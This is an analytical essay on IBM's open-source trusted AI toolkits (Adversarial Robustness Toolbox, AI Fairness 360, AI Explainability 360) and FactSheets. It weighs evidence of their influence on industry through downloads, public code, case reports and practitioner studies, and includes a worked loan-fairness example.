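# The influence of IBM's trusted AI toolkits on industry practice and AI governance

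## What IBM released and what would count as influence

IBM's trusted AI toolkits are three open-source software libraries for examining machine-learning models, which learn from past data to make predictions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. IBM Research released them between April 2018 and August 2019. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) tests models against deliberate attacks and helps defend them. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) measures and reduces differences in how a model treats groups of people, and AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) produces explanations of data and predictions. In August 2018, IBM Research also proposed FactSheets, documents that suppliers of AI services would complete for their customers.

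The toolkits have many downloads and citations, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) refers to the work in its guidance on AI risk. None of this shows that a company built a different model or rejected a bad one because of the toolkits. Judging that requires knowing what the toolkits do and what kind of evidence would connect them to a changed decision.

### The four products

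IBM released ART first, on 17 April 2018. It deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies them. Nicolae and Sinn (2018), in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, showed a photograph of a giant panda that a neural network labelled a capuchin after the addition of noise too faint for a person to see. The library's technical paper, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), defines an untargeted attack on a classifier C as adding a small perturbation ρ(x) to an input x such that C(x + ρ(x)) ≠ C(x).

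A user can run such attacks against a model and measure how much accuracy it loses. The user can then harden the model, for instance by adding attacked examples to its training data, or install a detector that flags suspicious inputs while the model is in use. IBM offered the library to researchers comparing new attacks and defences, and to developers securing applications. The first release handled neural networks in two programming frameworks and focused on images. The library has since expanded to cover four threats, listed on IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page: evasion (altering the inputs), poisoning (tampering with the training data), extraction (stealing a model by querying it) and inference (attacking the privacy of the training data). The Linux Foundation lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules on the project's site.

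FactSheets, which are documents rather than software, followed in August 2018. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) models them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's written assurance that a product meets a standard. Telecommunications and transport firms use such declarations. The supplier runs the tests itself, whereas certification requires an outside party to run them. A FactSheet covers an AI service, meaning a function that customers reach through the cloud and that may combine many models trained on many datasets. Its questions cover purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and the model versions). Examples include what the output is intended for, which datasets the supplier tested the service on, and whether anyone checked the training data for bias or the service for robustness against attack.

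Arnold and colleagues intended FactSheets for developers who buy a service without the expertise of the data scientists who built it. Suppliers could skip questions that did not apply and keep the details of an algorithm secret for competitive reasons. The paper's two completed examples describe fictitious services. Arnold and colleagues proposed that completion be voluntary at first and expected market feedback and peer pressure to make it a de facto requirement, much like the Energy Star label on appliances. They also wrote that FactSheets would become meaningful only once suppliers, customers, standards bodies and civil society had converged on common standards. On IBM's own terms, success therefore depended on what other organisations did with the idea.

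IBM released AIF360 on 19 September 2018, and Vanian (2018) reported the release in Fortune in *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AI Fairness 360* that the toolkit was meant mainly to move algorithms from fairness research into industrial use and to give researchers a common framework for sharing and evaluating them. The first version had 71 bias metrics, which compare a model's outcomes or errors between groups, and nine mitigation algorithms, which change the training data, the learning procedure or the finished predictions to reduce a measured difference. A companion website let business users try the tools without programming. In early mock-ups, visitors chose a dataset, one or two attributes to check and one metric from a list of up to five, but the team found that this overwhelmed even people familiar with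 AI. On the final site, the first step is only to choose one of three datasets.

IBM released AIX360, the last toolkit in the set, on 8 August 2019, according to Computerworld. The first version had eight explanation methods and two metrics of explanation quality. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argued that different people need different explanations, using a bank as its example. A loan officer checking a recommendation wants to see similar past applicants, which ProtoDash selects. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and the Contrastive Explanations Method identifies the features that mattered to the decision. An executive wants an overview of the whole model, for which ProfWeight trains a simpler model that people can read. The paper arranges these choices in a small decision tree, with question marks where the toolkit had no method.

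In 2020 IBM donated the three libraries, but not FactSheets, to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's body for open-source AI projects. LF AI's technical committee voted on the donation on 18 June, according to Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM. The news became public on 29 June through reports such as SiliconANGLE's *IBM donates machine learning tooling to enable ‘responsible’ AI* (2020). On 22 September LF AI (2020) announced that the legal formalities were complete and the toolkits had entered as incubation projects, its first stage of membership. ART later advanced to the graduate stage, with LF AI & Data, as the foundation was by then called, citing "thriving adoption" and contributions from multiple organisations. The transfer put the code under vendor-neutral governance, but according to IBM's project page, written after the transfer, an IBM team still leads ART's development.

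### A loan example

Suppose 100 people apply to a bank for a loan, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. The bank approves 25 applicants from group A and 15 from group B. AIF360's disparate impact metric divides group B's approval rate by group A's, which gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Equal rates would give 1. Another of its metrics, statistical parity difference, subtracts group A's rate from group B's. The result here is −0.20, and it would be 0 if the rates were equal.

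A well-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under the rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio of 0.60 is well below that. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other bodies published the rule in August 1978, four decades before the toolkit, in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978). The rule was written for hiring, not lending, and Arnold and colleagues cautioned that no such threshold holds regardless of context.

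Its official standing is also in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. American employers may soon have less reason to care what their ratio is.

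So far the bank has only measured something. To correct it, the bank could use reweighing, one of the nine mitigation algorithms. Reweighing gives every past application a weight, so that some records count for more than others when a model learns from them:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The label is the outcome, approved or rejected. The numerator is the share of records that would fall into a given combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually does. The bank approved 40% of all applicants, so an approved application from group B gets 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.15 = 1.33.

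| Past applications | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 25 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Group A, rejected | 25 | 1.20 | 30 |
| Group B, approved | 15 | 1.33 | 20 |
| Group B, rejected | 35 | 0.86 | 30 |

Both groups have a weighted approval rate of 20 out of 50, or 40%, so the disparate impact ratio of the weighted data is 1. The weighting does not affect any loan decisions until the bank trains a model on the weighted records and puts it into service. Even then, the formula does not guarantee that the model will approve 40% of new applicants in each group.

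How well this works depends on the data and the method. Bellamy and colleagues tried the nine algorithms on three public datasets, repeating each test over 25 random splits of the records. When they tested for racial bias in US census income data, reweighing improved the fairness metrics with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, also improved the metrics but lost much more accuracy. Two other methods that adjust finished predictions made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness. Results were least certain on a German credit dataset, which had only 1,000 records.

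Definitions of fairness conflict, and researchers have proved that no model can satisfy all of them at once, so the software leaves someone at the bank to choose which difference matters and whether it calls for a remedy. An analyst may compute 0.60, write it on a slide and change nothing. A download count doesn't distinguish that analyst from one who retrained the model.

### Four levels of influence

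Claims about the toolkits' influence fall into four levels, ordered by how much influence they would show if true. At the lowest level, people know of the work, as when a researcher cites the AIF360 paper or an agency lists the library as a resource. At the second, people try the tools by downloading the package or running a tutorial for a course. At the third, an organisation builds a tool into a system it relies on. The bank's software, for example, might compute the ratio every time staff retrain the lending model. At the highest level, the toolkits change a decision or a rule. The bank might withhold a model because of its 0.60 ratio, or a regulator might require suppliers to disclose the information a FactSheet covers.

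Evidence of influence at one level is weak evidence of influence at the next. People cite papers whose code they have never opened. Automated systems download a package again whenever they rebuild a program, so one team can account for many downloads. Even a working integration may produce a dashboard that no manager reads.

Influence also doesn't have to reach the levels in order. A FactSheet is a document, so trying it means filling one in, but a lawmaker could adopt the idea even if no company had done that. For FactSheets, the top level might be easier to reach than the third.

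The source of a claim matters as much as its level. Moore and colleagues wrote in a post that IBM became the first vendor to address AI bias in a real product when it put its bias algorithms into Watson OpenScale, its commercial system for managing AI models. This is third-level evidence, but it is IBM's claim about its own product. It is also not evidence about the open-source library, AIF360, because the post presents that library as the culmination of the earlier work.

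### Whose influence it is

Even if the bank adopts reweighing and approves more applicants from group B, IBM's share of the credit is unclear. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published the method in 2012, and a competent programmer could write it from the formula in an afternoon. *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, IBM Research's launch announcement, attributed the toolkit's nine algorithms to the wider research community and listed ten source papers, one of them by the IBM team. Irina Nicolae told Muppidi (2018), an IBM security executive, that ART was likewise designed to put "all methods existing in literature in the same place."

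AIX360 is the exception, because Mojsilovic's *Introducing AI Explainability 360* describes its first eight algorithms as recent creations of IBM Research. One of them, which learns short logical rules, had won an explainable machine learning challenge named after the credit-scoring firm FICO. A bank that uses rules learned this way has been influenced by IBM's work even if it never installs the toolkit.

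For the other two libraries, IBM mostly added packaging, which can matter a great deal. IBM gave AIF360's algorithms a single interface in the style of scikit-learn, a popular library that data scientists already knew, and released them under a licence that allows commercial use. The licence for Aequitas, a bias-auditing toolkit from the same year, did not allow commercial use. Within days of AIF360's release, an outside researcher offered to add his group's algorithm and told the team that the code was easy to follow. Some companies quite plausibly learned of these methods through IBM and would not have read the papers.

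But other groups packaged them too. Bellamy and colleagues listed seven earlier fairness libraries, two of which also offered mitigation, and claimed to be first only in combining metrics, mitigation, explanations and industrial usability. Microsoft Research started another competitor, Fairlearn, which a community of volunteers and firms now maintains. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes it alongside AIF360. In security, *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) introduced a rival to ART and cited comparable toolboxes from 2016 and 2017, before ART existed. Arya and colleagues compared AIX360 with eight other explainability toolkits in a table whose six columns they had chosen. AIX360 got ticks in all six, and no competitor got more than three.

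Other groups also proposed similar forms of documentation. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed datasheets, which record a dataset's origin, content and suggested uses, and Arnold and colleagues named that work as an inspiration for FactSheets. Researchers at Google introduced model cards, short reports on a trained model's intended use and performance, after the first version of the FactSheets paper was online. A company that now publishes its model's purpose, test results and known limits could have adopted the practice from any of the three.

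Better evidence of IBM's influence would be code that imports one of its libraries, a text that names its work, or a feature that the alternatives lack. FactSheets differ from the alternatives in scope because the supplier makes a declaration about a whole service rather than one dataset or model. Even this evidence has to be compared with what people would have done without IBM's work. A team that imports AIF360 might otherwise have used Fairlearn or divided 0.30 by 0.50 by hand, and usually the only way to find out which is from the team's own account of its choice.

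## Downloads, citations, courses and code that uses the toolkits

Download and star counts are the easiest evidence to find, but they mostly indicate awareness and trial, the two lowest levels of influence. Public code is more informative because it shows which functions people call. Evidence that a toolkit changed a decision is scarcer and comes largely from IBM.

### Downloads

Programmers usually install the three libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which logs every download. In mid-2026 Pepy, a site that compiles these logs, showed 1,904,906 total downloads of ART and 27,716 in the previous 30 days. About a year earlier ClickPy, a similar tracker, showed 1.5 million in total and 33,000 in a month. Demand for ART seems to have stayed level or fallen slightly over that year.

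AIF360's downloads are of the same order of magnitude. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 21,698 in a month in 2025. Cloudsmith's *aif360* page listed 8,384 in a week in 2026, equivalent to about 36,000 a month, but Cloudsmith does not explain how it counts. Some users install the library with conda, a separate package manager, for which Anaconda's *aif360* page lists 33,200 downloads in total. AIX360 has far fewer downloads. Ecosyste.ms' *aix360* page listed 873 in a month in spring 2024, and DepScope's *aix360* page listed 385 in a week in 2026.

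Pepy's download figures for ART include automated downloads, so they do not measure how many people use it. Many software teams use continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and tests a program whenever someone changes its code, and each rebuild can download ART again. A team whose server rebuilds its program 30 times on each of 21 working days could generate 630 downloads in a month. Forty-four such teams would account for all of ART's monthly downloads.

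The versions downloaded also suggest automation. Over a recent quarter, more than a third of ART's downloads were of older versions, although the latest had been out for about a year. Someone who installs a package by hand normally gets the newest version, so many of these downloads probably came from existing programs whose settings specify an old one.

Mirrors also inflate download counts. These are copies of the whole index that some organisations keep for security or reliability. They fetch new versions automatically, so a package's count jumps on release days, according to PyPI Stats. Analysts can remove this traffic because PyPI records which program made each download, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. But they can't tell a person from a build server by the program's name, since both commonly use pip, the standard installer.

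Installing AIF360 with all its extras can also add one download each to the counts for ART and Fairlearn, which DepScope lists among the packages that AIF360's optional features use.

Download counts can also understate use. If a bank's staff install AIF360 from the bank's internal mirror, PyPI records only the mirror's download. The counts show that ART and AIF360 still have users and that AIX360 has many fewer, but not how many organisations use the toolkits.

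### Stars and contributors

Stars on GitHub, which hosts the code, are public bookmarks that people rarely remove, so the total is a poor measure of current use. AIX360 had 923 stars in September 2021, by IBM's count, and 1,810 in 2026, according to SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI*. But its downloads averaged about 1,050 a month over its first two years, and later figures from Ecosyste.ms and DepScope suggest between 900 and 1,700 a month.

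Counts of ART's contributors depend heavily on how "contributor" is defined. In 2020 IBM Research credited ART with more than 40 contributors, 1,700 stars and nearly 500 forks, which are personal copies of the code that people often make so they can change it. When ART graduated at the Linux Foundation in December 2021, LF AI & Data reported 343 contributors, more than 2,800 stars and 775 forks. But by mid-2025 ClickPy counted only 138 people who had ever opened a pull request, the usual way for an outsider to propose a change to the code. The figure of 343 probably includes people who contributed in other ways, such as reporting a fault.

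ART's contributors come from 126 organisations, according to LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's project tracker, but only three active maintainers can accept changes. AIF360 depends more on a single developer. About 70 people have contributed code, but Samuel Hoffman of IBM made 160 of the 358 commits (recorded changes) that Ecosyste.ms had logged by May 2025.

GitHub users have also copied AIF360 more often than its main rival, Fairlearn. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined 61 fairness tools on GitHub and counted 838 forks of AIF360 and 418 of Fairlearn, though a fork may be just a student's copy. Both tools gained stars steadily between 2019 and 2024.

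### Maintenance and language models

AIF360's latest release, version 0.6.1, dates from 8 April 2024, according to RepositoryStats, and PyPI still listed it as the newest in autumn 2026. The project received only two commits in the year to May 2025. In August 2025 an automated check from the Open Source Security Foundation scored its maintenance zero out of ten because it found no commits and no activity on reported issues in the previous 90 days. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* page lists a later code change, on 13 November 2025.

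AIF360 has fared better than most fairness tools. Mim and colleagues used a statistical classifier to sort fairness tool projects by activity and labelled 62.7% of them inactive. They treated AIF360 as active, but a project needed only one commit in six months to qualify.

AIX360 has gone longest without a release. Its latest version, 0.3.0, came out on 1 July 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *Trusted-AI / AIX360* page. Its maintainers accepted three changes in the year to mid-2025, as Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / AIX360 issue stats* page shows. SourcePulse notes that the contrastive methods need Python 3.6, while most of the others need 3.10. A bank that wanted to use the contrastive methods to tell rejected applicants what to change would have to run a version of Python that stopped receiving security fixes in 2021.

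ART is in the best condition of the three. As of mid-2026, its latest release was version 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025. LFX Insights rates the project's health as "Fair", at 43 points out of 65, and attributes the lost points to the slow pace of development. The maintainers' median response time is 30 days.

Slow maintenance matters less for a formula than for the software that implements it. The formula for the disparate impact ratio hasn't changed since 2018, but an old library may be incompatible with new versions of the packages it relies on, and a company's security team may refuse software that nobody repairs promptly.

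A larger change since 2018 is the spread of large language models. Mim and colleagues found that activity surged in 2023 and 2024 around fairness tools for language, such as LangTest from John Snow Labs and Microsoft's SafeNLP. AIF360's metrics are awkward to apply to this work because they need a table with a group and an outcome for each person. A lending model produces such a table, but if a chatbot advises loan applicants, someone would have to decide which of its replies count as favourable and score them all before an analyst could compute a ratio.

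ART originally addressed a similarly narrow problem, in which small changes to an input make a classifier choose a different label. Talking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is a different kind of attack, since no label changes and the request need not resemble any harmless input. ART also covers other threats, some of which apply to language models too, such as poisoned training data and attacks on the privacy of that data. But all three toolkits were designed mainly for models that make predictions, and much of the new demand is for tools that work with other kinds of models.

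### What public code shows

*Fairness Set and Forgotten* (Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how people use AIF360. The University of Salerno team chose seven fairness toolkits, including AIF360 and Fairlearn, and sorted their functions into those that measure or display bias and those that try to reduce it. In March 2025 they searched GitHub for Python files and notebooks that import any of the seven and found 1,096 repositories.

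Two of the researchers then classified every repository by hand. Replication packages, which let others repeat the experiments in a research paper, made up 25.1%. Another 23.6% were academic or teaching material. Fairness tools accounted for 10.5% and general machine-learning tools for 7.7%. Only 31 repositories, or 2.8%, applied machine learning to a practical problem. The team then removed copies and repositories where the import appeared only in documentation, which left 20.

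The replication packages help explain what a citation of AIF360 shows. A researcher who invents a mitigation algorithm needs to compare it with older ones, and an obvious way is to run AIF360's versions of them on a public dataset. The resulting paper cites the toolkit as a benchmark, even if no lender or employer was involved. Other papers mention the toolkit only in passing. Mim and colleagues and Cannavale and colleagues both cite the AIF360 paper, but neither team used the toolkit to check a model for bias.

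The researchers found 106 places in the final versions of the 20 applied projects where the code calls, or runs, one of the toolkits' functions.

| Toolkit | Calls that measure bias | Calls that mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 50 | 1 |
| AIF360 | 34 | 6 |
| Aequitas | 11 | 0 |
| Themis-ML | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 99 | 7 |

Fairlearn had more calls than AIF360 despite having half as many forks. AIF360 accounted for six of the seven mitigation calls, which fits IBM's emphasis on mitigation, but six is very few for the feature meant to distinguish the toolkit. All seven calls were to methods that change the training procedure or the finished predictions, and none were to methods that change the training data, such as reweighing.

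Of 128 commits in the projects' histories that added, removed or altered toolkit calls, fewer than 5% had messages with words such as "debias" or "reweight". General model updates and uninformative messages such as "Add files via upload" were far more common. Mitigation functions had appeared in only four of the projects. Possible reasons include lost accuracy and the difficulty of fitting the methods into existing software, but code alone can't show which mattered.

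Cannavale and colleagues also measured how long calls stayed in the code. The median was about 620 days for metrics and 140 days for mitigation, and they concluded that developers "set and forget" their bias checks. The 620-day figure is hard to interpret because only one of the 20 projects, KServe, has more than 620 days between its first and last commits, according to the dates in the paper. Either KServe has enough of the calls to determine the median, or the lifetimes include time after developers had abandoned a project. Either way, the figure doesn't show that many teams kept checking their models for nearly two years.

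KServe, a platform for running trained models so that other programs can query them, is also the only one of the 20 that is widely used. It had 4,099 stars, and none of the others had more than two. An integration in KServe could make bias metrics available to many companies, which would be third-level influence. However, IBM helped found KServe in 2019 with Google, Bloomberg and others, so the integration may reflect IBM's own efforts more than outside demand.

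Most of the study's limitations would lead it to undercount. It covers public code on GitHub, but a bank would normally keep its lending software private. A company that computes the ratio with its own code would not appear either. The search also missed calls made under another name, such as when a programmer imports AdversarialDebiasing as AD, and the team did not estimate how many. The study left 18% of the repositories unclassified, some because their descriptions were missing or not in English.

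Excluding the 199 fairness and machine-learning tools may also matter, because people could use AIF360's methods through a library built on it without importing AIF360 themselves. The study is therefore good evidence that open applied projects rarely use these toolkits, but much weaker evidence about companies.

### Teaching

Cannavale and colleagues counted 258 repositories of demonstrations, tutorials and university experiments, more than eight times the number of applied projects. The count covers all seven toolkits, so AIF360's share is unknown.

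Some of the applied projects also look like coursework. Two of the 20 have the course code IE7374 in their names, and one of these also names the subject, machine learning operations (running models reliably in practice). Ten of the 20, including those two, have all their commits between 19 September and 17 December 2024, about the length of an autumn semester, which suggests that more of them are coursework. These ten predict stock prices, air quality and Parkinson's disease, among other things. If most of them are student projects, the number of applied projects outside universities is closer to ten than to 20.

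A bias metric is a convenient exercise for a course on running models because a student can add one to a project in a few lines of code. This is trial, the second level of influence. It may have later effects if graduates keep using such metrics in their jobs, but nobody seems to have followed students to see whether they do.

IBM also produced its own teaching material. By September 2021, AIX360 had five tutorials, covering fields such as lending and health care, and its team had given ten public presentations, whose recordings had 6,849 views. These figures come from *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the toolkit's developers on its impact.

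### Named users and reported cases

When ART graduated, Animesh Singh, who worked on IBM's Watson AI, named more than a dozen organisations among its "contributors and adopters". They included Intel, General Motors, Microsoft, DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the non-profit research organisation MITRE. The list doesn't separate those who wrote code for ART from those who used it, or give any example of what they did.

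A statement from Microsoft on the same occasion is more useful. Hyrum Anderson, an architect there, said that Counterfit, Microsoft's open-source tool for testing the security of AI systems, builds on frameworks like ART. This is third-level evidence, and it comes from a competitor of IBM's. Anderson's statement does not show how many security teams ran Counterfit or whether they changed a model afterwards.

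IBM also put the libraries into its own products. It added ART to Cloud Pak for Data, its commercial data platform, in 2020. By 2022 the platform included AIX360, which was also the basis of a commercial explanation library. These integrations made the libraries easier for customers to access, but IBM's use of its own software is weak evidence of wider appeal.

AIX360 has the most detailed accounts of use, all of them from Arya and colleagues. In one, a semiconductor manufacturer used a model to estimate chip quality during etching. Its engineers could not read an accurate neural network and wanted a decision tree, which they could. IBM's team used ProfWeight to transfer information from the network to a small tree, improving the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree pointed to certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some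 of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

This is the clearest case of a changed decision for any of the three toolkits. But Arya and colleagues do not name the manufacturer or report a comparison with a production line where the engineer changed nothing, so other causes could explain the rise. IBM's researchers did the modelling themselves, with an algorithm they had published in 2018, before AIX360 existed. The case is therefore better evidence for the algorithm when used with expert help than for the toolkit when outsiders download and use it on their own.

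In another case, the IT division of a large corporation had a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with nearly 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of the Contrastive Explanations Method's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach. The division then built the method into its platform for managing cloud services. This is third-level influence, although the experts judged whether the explanations sounded reasonable, not whether they were correct.

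The other cases involve learning. A financial institution asked IBM to train a new team of data scientists, who tried AIX360 on questions such as which features could change to alter a decision. The toolkit had prompted the team to ask some of these questions. A large group from a major financial regulator also asked IBM for help deciding how to update its rules on explanation. The group hoped that some of the techniques might form a basis for future regulation, but Arya and colleagues report no resulting rule.

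They also count IBM's prize in the FICO contest as impact. The winning model had two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. This is a good argument for readable models in lending. But the contest was in 2018, so the toolkit cannot have contributed to the result.

There is little independent evidence of AIX360's use. Arya and colleagues quote a data scientist at Ericsson who found the toolkit "most comprehensive", and describe a code contribution from a user, Floid Gilbert. In spring 2024 Ecosyste.ms counted 53 public repositories that depended on the library, but did not indicate what the repositories were for.

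## How developers and auditors work with the toolkits and FactSheets

Public code shows that a developer called a bias metric, but not why they chose it or whether they understood the result. Researchers have tried to find out by watching people use the toolkits and asking them about their work. Two studies gave developers AIF360. The others examine fairness toolkits or fairness work in general.

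### First attempts with AIF360

In an early study, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Wesley Deng and colleagues observed 11 people from industry who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each participant first built a model to predict which pupils needed tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools. They then spent about half an hour exploring AIF360 and Fairlearn, picked one, and tried to apply it while thinking aloud.

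Seven participants tried to make their models fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes such as sex. This often fails because other attributes can stand in for the missing one, a problem none of the seven considered. The approach would also make AIF360 harder to use. For example, a bank that deletes the group column from its loan records can no longer compute the disparate impact ratio or the reweighing weights.

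The toolkits also changed how some participants framed the problem. Seven had started with regression, which predicts a number such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification, which predicts a category such as "needs tutoring", after learning that the toolkits supported it better. They made the change to fit the software rather than to help the pupils. A survey respondent reported the same limitation, writing that AIF360 was hard to apply to many of their models and offered little guidance on regression.

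Most participants copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through the implications of the choice of metric or sensitive attribute. An hour-long interview encourages shortcuts, but participants said they worked under similar pressure in their jobs. In the survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

Participants valued AIF360 mostly as a reference work. One liked its broad view of current techniques and its list of papers, and two who were thinking of building their own tools praised how it organised or listed its methods. Eight of the 11 remarked on how closely Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn, which they already used. IBM had also given AIF360 a scikit-learn-style interface to suit users of that library, and considered it a selling point, but Fairlearn seems to have done better on this feature.

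Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners online. Fifty-six completed at least one section but only 21 finished, so the answers probably overrepresent people with a strong interest in fairness. Of the 39 who gave reasons for exploring a toolkit, 32 wanted to learn fairness concepts. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. In the other organisations, an analyst who found a ratio of 0.60 might not have known whom to tell.

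### The checkbox charge

Critics often say that fairness toolkits reduce fairness to what a metric measures. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) makes a legal version of this argument. The four-fifths rule is only one part of US discrimination law on disparate impact. Computer scientists turned it into a "disparate impact metric", and developers then built the rule into popular toolkits without its legal nuances.

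AIF360's disparate impact metric shares its name with a legal concept. In the loan example it returns 0.60, but it doesn't measure whether the bank had a legitimate reason for its criteria or could have used less discriminatory ones, and both questions matter in a legal dispute. An analyst who sees 0.85 and concludes that there is no disparate impact has made a legal judgement that the calculation can't support.

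In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues at Delft University of Technology examined whether developers use toolkits this way. They interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had used Fairlearn, 9 had used AIF360 and 10 had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness. All 30 worked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The 10 novices then took a tutorial, five on Fairlearn and five on AIF360, and worked on a second task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

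Before the tutorial, fairness did not come naturally to the novices. Afterwards they discussed unfair outputs, weighed metrics against one another and thought about remedies. But six of the ten took the toolkit at face value. They applied every metric on offer without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once some metric, often an arbitrary one, reached a certain value. So did four of nine participants with moderate experience of fairness and two of the 11 with the most. (These groups reflect experience, not which toolkit people had used, although the sizes match.)

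The charge therefore applies to 12 of the 30 participants. The decline with experience is plausible but uncertain because the groups are so small. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a probability of about 8% that chance alone would produce a gap at least as extreme as the one between the novices and the most experienced group.

Balayn and colleagues found no evidence for the stronger charge that toolkits make people forget harms that no metric covers, such as offensive categories in a dataset or a system that nobody should build at all. They also found no evidence that toolkits made people more attentive to such harms, and no notable difference between AIF360 and Fairlearn users in how they thought about harm.

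How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without reflecting on what it meant. All ten participants who had dealt more with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged their choices by the case at hand. The novices may also have benefited from conversation, since the interviewers kept asking about harms. No comparison group did the second task without a tutorial. When asked whether the toolkit had changed their perspective, one participant gave more credit to the discussion.

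IBM can reply that it never presented AIF360 as a complete test of fairness. According to Deng and colleagues, IBM says people should use the toolkit only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. Lending qualifies, but a chatbot's advice generally would not. In its launch post, IBM Research called machine learning "always a form of statistical discrimination" that becomes objectionable when it gives privileged groups a systematic advantage. A person still has to decide which advantages are objectionable. The number of metrics also counts against the idea that one figure can settle whether a model is fair. One Delft participant thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was showing people that no fixed set of steps produces a fair model.

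This is a good answer to the accusation that IBM oversold the toolkit, but a weaker one to the concern about how people use it. The five participants who switched to classification had noticed a limit of the software and changed their problem to fit it. Balayn and colleagues also observed that practitioners did not always seem to consider the warnings already in Fairlearn. Written guidance most helps careful users, who are the least likely to treat a metric as a checkbox.

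### Habit, deadlines and employers

Some of the obstacles have little to do with the toolkits. Participants in the Delft study often said that whoever requested a model had the final say on deploying it. One participant doubted that a company could publicly admit to using methods that flip some of a model's outputs, as reject option classification does. That may be one reason mitigation is so rare in public code.

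In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) studied which factors best predict whether people adopt fairness toolkits. They surveyed 181 people through the research recruitment platform Prolific, giving preference to those who knew about fairness tools. Only 14% were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists. The survey covered toolkits in general, so its results can't be attributed to AIF360 specifically.

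Expected usefulness was the best predictor of intention to use a toolkit. With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in expected usefulness went with a rise of 0.47 in intention. Habit came next, at 0.32. Habit was the best predictor of actual use, at 0.54, compared with 0.16 for intention. Ease of use, colleagues' opinions and organisational support had no statistically significant effect.

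The result for habit is less informative than it looks, because people who use a tool often are likely to call using it a habit. The study also measured use with a single self-report question. The finding on organisational support seems to conflict with the earlier survey, in which 22 of 24 respondents said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Both could be true if a manager's demand leads to a fairness test but the developer chooses the tool.

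Interviews at one company suggest that many teams never reach that choice. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. Their projects included translating sign language, recognising faces, modelling equipment for the energy industry and using language models in education. The teams improvised their tests for bias. They changed the shirts, positions and hands of people in images, generated synthetic examples of underrepresented groups, and checked accuracy, precision and recall.

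These last three measure general performance and reveal a disparity only if someone calculates them separately for each group. Participants complained of short deadlines, poor data and a lack of specialised tools, even though AIF360 had been free to download for almost six years when the interviews took place in mid-2024. de Souza Santos and colleagues concluded that teams rarely incorporate published fairness tools into everyday testing. They do not mention AIF360, and their interview guide did not ask about particular toolkits, so they can't show whether participants had rejected it or never heard of it. AIF360 would also have been a poor fit for the projects that dealt with images or text.

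The problem extends beyond one company. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries. They found that teams often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. A better toolkit would make fairness work quicker, but it would not make teams give it higher priority.

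### A trial of FactSheets in health care

FactSheets require a different kind of effort, because somebody has to collect information from across an organisation and write it down. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for this and reports its use for nearly two dozen models. Whoever writes a FactSheet first finds out what its readers need, then designs a template, fills it in, and revises it after readers have tried it.

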